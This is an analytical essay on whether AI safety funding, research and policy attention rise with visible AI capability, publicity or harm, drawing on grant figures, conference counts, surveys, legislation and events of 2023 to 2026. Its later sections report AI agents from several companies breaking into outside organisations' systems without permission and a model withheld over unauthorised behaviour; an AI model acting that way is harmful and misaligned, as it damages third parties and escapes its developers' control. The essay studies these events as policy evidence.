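Governments moved faster. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. That was more than Open Philanthropy (about $46 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $30 million) together gave to AI safety that year, although the government didn't have to spend its money in a single year. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety grants over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Companies followed when the Frontier Model Forum,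 an industry body, announced a $10 million safety fund in October 2023 and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants that December.

A forecast from before ChatGPT provides a rough test of whether private funding jumped. In July 2022, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the donor's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021 and extended it. The line reached $105 million in 2025, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected only about $70 million. The line implies a little over $80 million for 2023, well above the $46 million that the donor gave. It implies about $93 million for 2024, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for that year and $351 million for 2025.

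The comparison is imperfect. The 2024 and 2025 figures cover technical safety, security and field-building, a slightly different category from the one used to fit the trend line, and the line fit its own data poorly. These problems could explain much of the gap in 2024 but are unlikely to explain the threefold gap in 2025. Private funding did depart from its earlier trend, but in 2024 at the earliest, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

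Funding has risen even faster since. Coefficient Giving said in the same announcement that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

The head of the programme attributes the urgency to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies, and personal experience of using AI every day. This donor is giving more because AI looks more capable, as the salience claim holds. But according to the same announcement, "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money received now is worth more than money received in two years. The donor seems to believe that visible capability affects how much people give, while calendar time limits what recipients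 can do with the money. If so, the salience claim could be right about funding, and premise 4, that effort moved earlier is as good as the effort it replaces, could still be false.

Coefficient Giving's letter gives a different explanation for the rise in technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In early 2025, its staff saw that better models were making safety experiments more practical, and concluded that the field now lacked funding and talent more than ideas. On this account, funding rose because researchers could do more with the models. This is close to Christiano's claim that safety work becomes more productive as AI improves, but here the donor also responded by funding more of it.

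Other donors are also giving more. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. At its first-half pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025, is likely to give about $250 million in 2026. The main funders together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these totals count some grants twice because funders give to one another.

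Some of this money comes from the AI boom. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its budget depends on the company's valuation. Better models make AI companies more valuable, and some owners give away part of their gains, so safety effort can follow capability without anyone becoming alarmed. The boom also pays for far more work on capabilities than on safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has hardly reacted to ChatGPT. Its main backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported AI safety through it since 2019. The fund gave the field about $30 million in 2023 and $35 million in 2025, and plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Perhaps a donor already worried about the risks had less to learn from ChatGPT. If so, the salience claim applies mainly to newcomers, and the effort of people convinced early depends more on how much money and time they have.

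### Would the growth have come anyway?

The number of safety papers might have risen only because machine learning research grew as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research overall more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have much effect. The conference figures account for this growth by giving safety's share of accepted papers, which can't rise just because the conferences got bigger.

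But safety's share of all papers doesn't account for the shift towards language models. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, articles on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 213% for AI in medicine and 165% for autonomous systems. A lot of safety research is about language models. The conference count includes 286 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards, and much of this work needs a chatbot to test. Suppose one in ten language-model researchers has always worked on safety, and fewer in other areas have. If half the profession moves to language models, safety's share of all papers rises even though nobody has become more worried.

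This possibility matters less for the argument about acceleration, because we can estimate how much research would be lost with a year if we know that effort rises with capability, whatever the motive. It casts more doubt on the idea that frightening systems will bring in still more people, since researchers who came because language models were popular might leave when another subject becomes popular.

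Relabelling is harder to rule out. As ETO points out, AI safety has no journal of record and no widely accepted boundaries, so people writing or counting papers have plenty of freedom to decide what qualifies. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment research to include fine-tuning and RLHF. Under that definition, the work that Christiano had to defend against critics in the safety community counts as safety research.

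Alignment training is the second-largest group in the conference count, with 457 papers, a fifth of the total. Some of these are surely about making chatbots more pleasant to use. The language model that sorted the papers was given only titles and abstracts, so its count would rise if more authors began to mention safety in their abstracts after 2022, even if the research stayed the same.

At least part of the growth must be new work, though. The team found almost no early papers on dangerous-capability tests, on scheming and deception by AI systems, or on monitoring AI systems, so there was little older work to relabel. It has since counted 142 papers on these subjects. But they are only 6% of the total, and it is unknown how much of the rest is new in substance.

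The calendar claim's best explanation is field-building from before 2022. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety since 2015. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a programme that pairs trainee safety researchers with experienced mentors. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. People who entered through programmes like this in 2021 or 2022 would have been publishing by 2024 even if ChatGPT had not been released.

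MATS and Open Philanthropy are linked to too few papers to explain the jump directly. MATS led 48 of the 2,328 conference papers (2%), more than any other organisation, and Open Philanthropy is credited in the acknowledgments of 120 (5%). Early field-building explains the founding dates of technical groups much better, since most of those that started in 2021 and 2022 grew out of an existing community.

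The response to ChatGPT may also have depended partly on capacity that the field had taken years to build. In the summer of 2023, MATS had 460 applicants for about 60 places. Some of them probably applied because of ChatGPT, though there is no count of how many. If ChatGPT had come out in 2018, the same people would have found no MATS to apply to, few organisations to join and hardly anyone to supervise them. The response would probably have been earlier but smaller.

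## Did policy attention jump, and did it last?

A legislator can introduce a bill within weeks, while a new researcher takes years to train. If safety effort follows visible capability, ChatGPT should therefore have affected policy sooner than it affected conference papers. But politicians can also drop a subject quickly, and a burst of concern in 2023 helps much less if it has gone by the time dangerous systems arrive.

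### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 officials in the spring of 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

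The rise remains after adjusting for the officials' party, age, gender and education and for the kind of place they represent. Average agreement rose 0.37 points in a year on a five-point scale, about half the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Agreement rose more among Republicans, but the difference between the parties isn't statistically significant and could be due to chance.

The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in opinion on particular effects of AI up to 2050, such as lost jobs, or on fifteen specific policies, such as stronger antitrust rules and audits of hiring software. But each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so the survey could easily have missed a modest shift. Officials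 seem to have decided that someone should regulate AI without becoming more supportive of any particular rule. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI themselves, and most didn't expect their local government to face such decisions in the next few years.

Hatz and colleagues write that they can't rule out other influences over the same twelve months. They mostly list other AI products, including the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, GPT-4, and the chatbots from Microsoft and Google. These make it hard to credit ChatGPT alone, but they are consistent with the salience claim, since each made AI look more capable. Different people answered each year, so the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind. It also has no earlier wave, so support might already have been rising before 2022. But it can't have been rising at anything like 18 points a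 year for long, because at that rate everyone would have agreed by the end of 2025.

This is good evidence that opinion responded to visible capability, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about safety effort, because an official can agree with a survey statement without acting on it.

### Bills, hearings and headlines

Members of Congress proposed 88 bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440% increase according to Hatz and colleagues, which implies about 35 in 2022. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and only 14 of the 191 became law. Those laws dealt with matters such as police use of AI, profiling, deepfakes in political advertising, and working groups to study AI. They would do little about an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

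Hearings are a better measure because those on AI take limited committee time from other subjects. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The sevenfold rise from 2022 to 2023 is too abrupt to be part of a steady trend.

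News coverage jumped by a similar factor. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Two people also separately read 400 sentences that involved danger or risk, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The share in which it was rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's.

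The sixfold rise is probably somewhat too high. The team found its articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the release, though Fox had surely published more than that. There would still be a rise after a sizeable correction, but the sample ends in May 2023, so it can't show how long the interest lasted.

Newspapers can also cover a subject that politicians leave alone. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. The number climbed quickly from January 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, and politicians 14. Politicians mostly didn't discuss risk, and none wrote about long-term risk, which the study defines as hypothetical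 or existential danger. Eleven articles discussed long-term risk, four of them by the same mathematician.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate, which is unusual in a country where parties have traditionally shaped opinion. This may be partly because Sweden leaves much of its AI regulation to the European Union, which gave its politicians less reason to write about it. The sample is small, and politicians have other ways to act than writing for newspapers. Even so, the study is a useful check on the American figures. ChatGPT made AI a public subject in both countries, but Sweden's elected politicians took little part in the debate in the first year.

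### Alarm and boredom

Political scientists call an event that suddenly concentrates attention on a problem a *focusing event*. The usual examples are disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) also treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, although it was a product launch that OpenAI wanted people to notice and it didn't need to cause harm to draw attention. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, drew much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues think this was partly because far more people write for a living than draw.

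A study of 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million people in the two months after its launch, found that the conversation became more critical, mainly because sceptical people joined later, while the early enthusiasts largely kept their views. Programmers and people in mathematical jobs tended to speak up first, and people whose work depends on writing came later. So the response lag differs between groups even when everyone can try the same product on the same day.

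Sudden attention may not last. The standard account is the *issue-attention cycle*, which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly doesn't track real conditions. In the first of the cycle's five stages, a problem exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. Next, people realise what a solution would cost. They get bored and interest declines, and finally the issue settles into a long period of occasional, weaker attention. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) note that Downs wrote soon after the first Earth Day, while concern about the environment was still rising, so the decline was partly a prediction.

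Downs worked from his impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using the official US government manual for 1933 to 1982 to count 2,071 times that Washington created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defence, for example, had 13 such events in the part of the 1930s that the data cover, 250 in the 1940s, 81 in the 1950s and 29 in the 1960s. They compared these peaks with opinion polls and found that the government was busiest at or just after the height of public concern.

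But activity stayed above its starting level. In five policy areas with data from both sides of the peak, there was on average 66% more activity after it than before. By then, governments had set up agencies with staff, budgets and people who relied on them, and these agencies kept the subject alive. Downs also expected issues that had been through the cycle to keep more attention than new ones. The measure is imperfect, since an official can reorganise an agency without changing what it does, and a world war is very different from a burst of interest in ecology. Still, the evidence makes it reasonable to expect policy attention to AI to fall from its peak and settle above its old level.

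Funding for epidemic preparedness jumped after 2001, but only part of the increase lasted. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress sharply increased the grants that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives to state and local health departments for emergencies, to more than $900 million a year. By 2019 the grants had fallen below $700 million, about half the 2002 amount after inflation, although the danger of an epidemic hadn't shrunk. Covid-19 arrived the next year. Even so, the 2019 grants were many times what health departments had received for this purpose before 2001.

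### From Bletchley to Paris

Policy attention to AI safety probably peaked in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. Two days later the British government opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced plans for an AI safety institute to test advanced models.

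The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, stayed focused on safety. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers had dropped safety from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Sixty countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The British government had different objections, including that the declaration did not cover national security in enough depth.

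President Trump had already revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Within days of the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to matters such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving out bias and free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

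This looks like Downs's cycle, with alarmed discovery in 2023, growing worry about the cost of regulation in 2024 and decline in 2025. But the largest reversal came from the election of a party that had promised to repeal the order, and had little to do with boredom. And if policy effort had depended on how capable AI looked, Washington should have done more about safety in 2025 than in 2023, because AI was becoming visibly more capable throughout.

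The survey of local officials further complicates the salience claim. After ChatGPT, support for regulation grew most among Republican officials, but a Republican president then scrapped the main federal measure. The officials were answering a general question, and their party's national leaders had other concerns, chiefly competition with China and the interests of the AI industry. Visible capability seems to have made AI a more important subject in both parties without settling what anyone would do about it.

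### What survived

Peters and Hogwood distinguish three things that can happen to an organisation after it is founded. The government can keep it as it is, abolish it, or replace it with something aimed at similar problems. All three happened to the work that began in 2023.

The executive order lasted less than fifteen months before another president revoked it, which took only a signature. The American institute was replaced, but its successor stayed within the Commerce Department's standards agency and kept testing models. In the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The British institute kept its staff, whose jobs hadn't existed before ChatGPT, and most of its work. The summits continued but lost their original purpose.

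Legislation did better. The table shows the available counts for the United States. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 88 | 181 | – | – |
| AI bills introduced in the states | about 35 | 191 | 634 | 1,208 |
| AI laws passed in the states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |

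The state rows combine trackers that disagree widely. The counts of laws for 2023 and 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the 2025 count of 150 comes from the next edition. Stanford HAI counted 49 laws for 2023, while Hatz and colleagues counted 14. The bill counts for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. The Cato Institute (2025) cites another count, by the National Conference of State Legislatures, of more than 1,000 bills in 2025, with about 100 measures enacted. That is over twice the number of bills in 2024.

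All the trackers show more activity by state legislators in 2025, three years after ChatGPT, than in 2024. But MultiState's figures show that the number of bills almost doubled while the number of laws rose by 45%, so the share of bills that passed fell from 16% to 12%. Colorado, which passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed the law's main duties until mid-2026 while it considered changes. Texas passed a much narrower act than its sponsors had first proposed. Legislators had begun to see what regulation would cost, as Downs would expect in his third stage.

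Hearings also fit the pattern that Peters and Hogwood found. Congress heard fewer AI witnesses in 2025 than in 2023, but more than five times as many as in 2022. Companies' share of the witnesses grew from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, while the shares from government and universities fell. A chip company's testimony about energy supply counts the same as testimony about loss of control, so the total probably overstates how much attention to safety lasted.

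Counts of federal regulations have the same defect to a greater degree, because a government can issue many regulations about AI while doing less to make it safe. Stanford HAI finds 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, and the number has stayed high since rising sharply after 2022. Yet Washington turned towards deregulation in 2025. In May, the new administration rescinded a rule the institute describes, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights.

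The measures that apply most directly to advanced systems came late. California's governor vetoed a safety bill for large models in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose models, including risk assessments for the most powerful ones. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, so ChatGPT can't have caused it, but legislators settled the rules on general-purpose models during 2023, when those models were getting wide public attention.

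These laws took years to pass and came into force after the excitement had cooled, but they are hard to remove. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. President Trump couldn't repeal state laws by signature, as he had repealed Biden's order. In December he signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding depend on states holding back from regulating AI.

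By the end of 2025, policy attention had passed its peak. Laws and some specialist jobs remained, but most measures that depended on the goodwill of whoever was in office had ended or changed purpose. Philanthropic funding for safety more than doubled in the year the US government turned against regulation, which suggests that donors were responding more to the technology than to politics. Public attention returned in 2026 after a series of incidents involving AI agents, though people may have been reacting more to harm than to capability.

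### What fading does to the arithmetic

In the formula for the salience claim, effort depended only on the level of capability. If attention fades, effort also depends on the time since the last visible jump, which changes the downside of acceleration.

Suppose each jump lifts policy effort to 100 units a year, after which effort falls by half every year until the next jump restores it. If the jumps come two years apart, each brings in 108 units of work before the next. The uniform speed-up from the earlier example shortens every stage by a fifth, so the jumps come 1.6 years apart and each brings in 97 units, a loss of 11%. Without fading, the loss would have been 20%. A uniform speed-up loses less work when effort fades because the time it removes comes at the end of each wave, when few people are still working on the problem.

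That supports the case for treating acceleration as less harmful. But fading attention weakens the version of the argument that looked strongest at the start, in which a public product makes existing abilities obvious. If one such wake-up came two years before dangerous AI, with nothing comparable in between, policy effort would average 36 units in the final year. Moving the wake-up a year earlier without changing when dangerous AI arrives would raise total effort by 18 units but cut effort in the final year from 36 to 18. If the final year matters most, as Christiano thought, the earlier wake-up could do more harm than good. Effort would also fade if companies stopped releasing their best systems, because the public would have nothing new to react to during the most dangerous period.

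Institutions reduce both effects. If half of each surge becomes permanent as laws and salaried staff and the other half fades, the uniform speed-up reduces the work done by 17%, close to the 20% reduction without fading. A long quiet spell before the end also matters less, because effort never drops below 50.

The hearings suggest that attention fades more slowly than the assumed halving every year. They had 113 more witnesses in 2023 than in 2022, and in 2025 they still had 84 more than in 2022. If that decline is typical, attention takes nearly five years to fall by half, and the loss from the uniform speed-up is about 18%, barely different from the loss with no fading. Biden's order implies much faster fading, since it went from full force to no force in fifteen months.

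The hearings probably make attention look more durable than it is. Companies released several striking new models in 2024 and 2025, and each may have renewed the interest that ChatGPT created. To measure how quickly concern fades, we would need a few years without visible AI progress, and we have not had such a period since 2022.

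## Is it capability, publicity or harm that draws the effort?

Public attention to AI returned in 2026 after AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations. When people's concern about AI grows, they could be responding to *capability* (what AI can do when someone measures it), *publicity* (what people have seen it do, which is what changes capability salience) or *harm* (damage it has already caused).

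Acceleration always makes capabilities arrive earlier, but it may not bring publicity, and it leads to harm only when someone uses the system badly or loses control of it.

### ChatGPT and the models before it

ChatGPT drew far more publicity than earlier models but was only slightly more capable. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said that it wasn't fundamentally more capable than the company's existing models. Developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, and that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

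OpenAI's staff didn't expect the reaction either, although they knew what the model could do. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. An unsigned article on techyes (2024) says that OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. The article is a weak source, but its story fits what Leike and Schulman said.

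All this supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT exposed a mismatch between what people thought language models could do and what they already could, but some readers of his post disagreed. One had been unimpressed by an earlier OpenAI model in small Turing tests, which check whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another found the older interface about as convenient but thought ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for much longer. If they were right, people were partly reacting to a real improvement that benchmarks missed. Capability and publicity are hard to separate here because, for most users, a model that is easier to talk to is more capable.

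The quiet response to GPT-3 in 2020 gives the publicity explanation some support. Few people outside the industry used GPT-3, and safety's share of papers at the main conferences was the same in 2021 as in 2020. But GPT-3 was also a worse model than ChatGPT, and Christiano himself said that capability rose significantly between the two, so lower capability could also explain the quiet response. The models that developers could use in early 2022 are a better comparison because they were nearly as capable as ChatGPT and caused no public stir.

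Former OpenAI staff founded safety groups in 2021, possibly in response to GPT-3. If so, capability can be enough to make specialists act, since they can judge it for themselves, while most other people need publicity.

If publicity drives safety effort, ChatGPT could have brought that effort forward by more than it brought forward dangerous AI. Christiano thought public awareness would have caught up with AI's capabilities anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. He estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later. On those figures, the release added 11 to 14 weeks between the public becoming aware and powerful AI arriving. A critic under his post put the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks, which would make the result anything from a seven-week gain to a slight loss. Both estimates are guesses, but they show how,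 under the salience claim, a release that adds much publicity and little capability can gain more time for safety work than it loses.

### A year when the best model barely improved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use it to check whether safety effort grew fastest when capability did.

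The best score on the index that Epoch AI reports rose only from 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 130.0 in June 2024, a little over three points a year. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months.

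Researchers submitted their papers for the 2024 conferences between September 2023 and May 2024, during the slow period, and safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled. Over the next year the best score rose by about 17 points, but the share grew by less than half. If researchers were responding to measured capability as it rose, the share should have grown more in the second year. Publicity explains the timing better, since the public's view of AI changed a great deal between late 2022 and mid-2023.

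However, a delayed response to GPT-4 would look much the same. GPT-4 was a large step up in capability, and a researcher who switched topics in March 2023 would have needed time to read the literature, run experiments and write them up. Most of the resulting papers would have appeared at the 2024 conferences, when the index was nearly flat. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, so a lag of about a year fits both explanations.

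If researchers respond to capability with a lag of about a year, the big gains of late 2024 and early 2025 should have produced another surge in safety papers submitted from autumn 2025 onwards. Safety's share of papers did grow at the 2026 conferences, but no faster than its long-run rate. That counts slightly against the lagged explanation, although the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS, and a share can't keep tripling for long.

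The index's scores also have wide margins of error. For o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the 90% interval is about five points wide, so the true gain over the slow period might have been much smaller or larger than 4.2. Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024, just before the end of the slow period used here. Moving the boundary by a few weeks makes little difference, because most of the 2024 conference papers were already finished by then.

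Government policy follows the index even less closely. The best score rose from about 143 in December 2024 to 154 in November 2025, while Washington was dismantling safety rules. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. It is hard to name a law or agency that resulted from any of the ordinary changes in the lead. Officials seem to have treated a slightly better model every few weeks as normal.

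### A model that the public couldn't use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws on its own. The company said the model was too powerful for public release and limited it to a small group of large technology and finance companies. This was a jump in capability with publicity but without public access, nearly the reverse of ChatGPT.

The response was fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Alarm prompted some of that work, but Anthropic's partners also found some of the flaws by using the model itself. Fixing software flaws doesn't make AI safe, but it limits the damage a dangerous model can do.

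On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber defence that lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp change of direction. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up policy work that had already begun. Trump had postponed the signing in May because he feared the order would hold back the industry, and an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days for testing. So publicity about one dangerous ability moved the government after a year of rising benchmark scores had not, though the resulting measure was voluntary.

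Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an account of this in June that is close to the salience claim. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that most policymakers had been hard to convince while AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and that Mythos had made its power and risks undeniable. He also thought the early government actions were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company's model as a turning point, but the dates support his main claim.

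### After the break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its systems had broken into three organisations, Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model had broken into one, and Google disclosed on 18 September that its model had broken into three. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases by date. They are the closest thing so far to a test of whether harm triggers safety effort. The public already knew from Mythos that AI could find security flaws, and in July it learned that AI systems had got into other people's computers without permission.

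The first big response came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI progress deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. They asked only for the means to slow down, though ABC11 presented the letter as a call to do so in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

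The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They gave this, rather than the break-ins, as their reason for the letter. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. The break-ins are also an unlikely cause because collecting more than 1,100 signatures probably took longer than a week. The letter therefore looks like a response to capability, both existing and expected, by people close enough to see it.

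The training pauses are harder to assign to one cause. In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, attributes this to the company's discovery that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. That explanation again points to capability, this time observed inside the company. But the discovery came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and having just had to explain that incident, OpenAI had good reason to take the next warning seriously. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

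The clearest candidate for a response to harm is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. This voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing dealt with whether developers could control their own systems, the problem the break-ins had exposed, whereas the June order had dealt mainly with protecting networks from people armed with powerful models. This difference in content is better evidence of a response to harm than the timing is, since many other things happened that summer.

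Companies went somewhat further than the accord required. In September, Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work within a company with access like an employee's. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work, and proposed legislation to make such evaluators compulsory. The same month, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

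These commitments have already slipped. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. According to Rodriguez, the testers who examined Astra told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Voters had become concerned too, although harm was probably only part of the reason. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash in the November congressional elections. He cited polls in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. Many of those worried about its speed may have been thinking about jobs or electricity prices. Their concern doesn't guarantee a law.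 Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

Donors seem to have followed capability more than harm. Coefficient Giving made large commitments in August, just after the first disclosures, but grants of that size take months to prepare, and it mostly cited AI's growing capability as its reason.

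Unlike the other responses, a pause adds time without adding people. In the five-level example from earlier, a six-week pause at the last level adds about 33 researcher-years, a third of the loss from an early shift of one year. That would be a real gain if the whole industry paused, but if only one company stops, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway.

### When the acceleration is out of sight

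If effort follows publicity, acceleration inside a laboratory is much worse than acceleration in public. Suppose that in the five-level example a company uses an automated research system to reach dangerous AI a year early and keeps the intermediate models to itself. Outsiders see the same public models on the same dates, so effort in the first four years is unchanged and the fifth year of effort is lost. The field loses 290 researcher-years, the same as under the calendar claim. If companies also stop releasing anything beyond the third level, effort stays at 170 in the fourth year, and the loss rises to 340, or 37% of the total, which is more than under the calendar claim.

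Mythos shows that withholding a model doesn't always hide it. Anthropic publicly described what the model could do, let selected companies confirm it, and got a government response within about two months. But Anthropic chose to announce it. A company that feared regulation, or wanted to keep a lead over its rivals, could have said much less. The employees who signed the July letter worried about automated AI research, which happens mostly inside companies and is easy to keep quiet. Restricted models still get publicity when developers disclose what they find, so a legal duty to disclose would make the salience claim more dependable.

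If harm is the trigger, the main difficulty is that the response begins late, because AI has to be capable of serious damage before it can cause any. Suppose effort stays at 100 units a year until a serious incident at the fourth level and then jumps to 290. Skipping the first level loses only 100 units of effort, as under the ordinary salience claim, so a defender of the argument can still say that early acceleration loses little. But it doesn't give the field any more time after the incident, because the incident and the dangerous system both arrive a year earlier and are still two years apart. A uniform speed-up cuts those two years to about 19 months, and a sudden acceleration at the end could remove most of them.

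Faster progress also leaves less time for warnings. Suppose AI at a given level has a 5% chance each month of causing an incident serious enough to alarm people. The chance of at least one incident is 46% if AI stays at that level for a year, and 26% if it stays there for six months. The 5% rate is invented, and wider use of AI could raise it, but if progress is fast enough, the world may reach dangerous systems without any useful warning.

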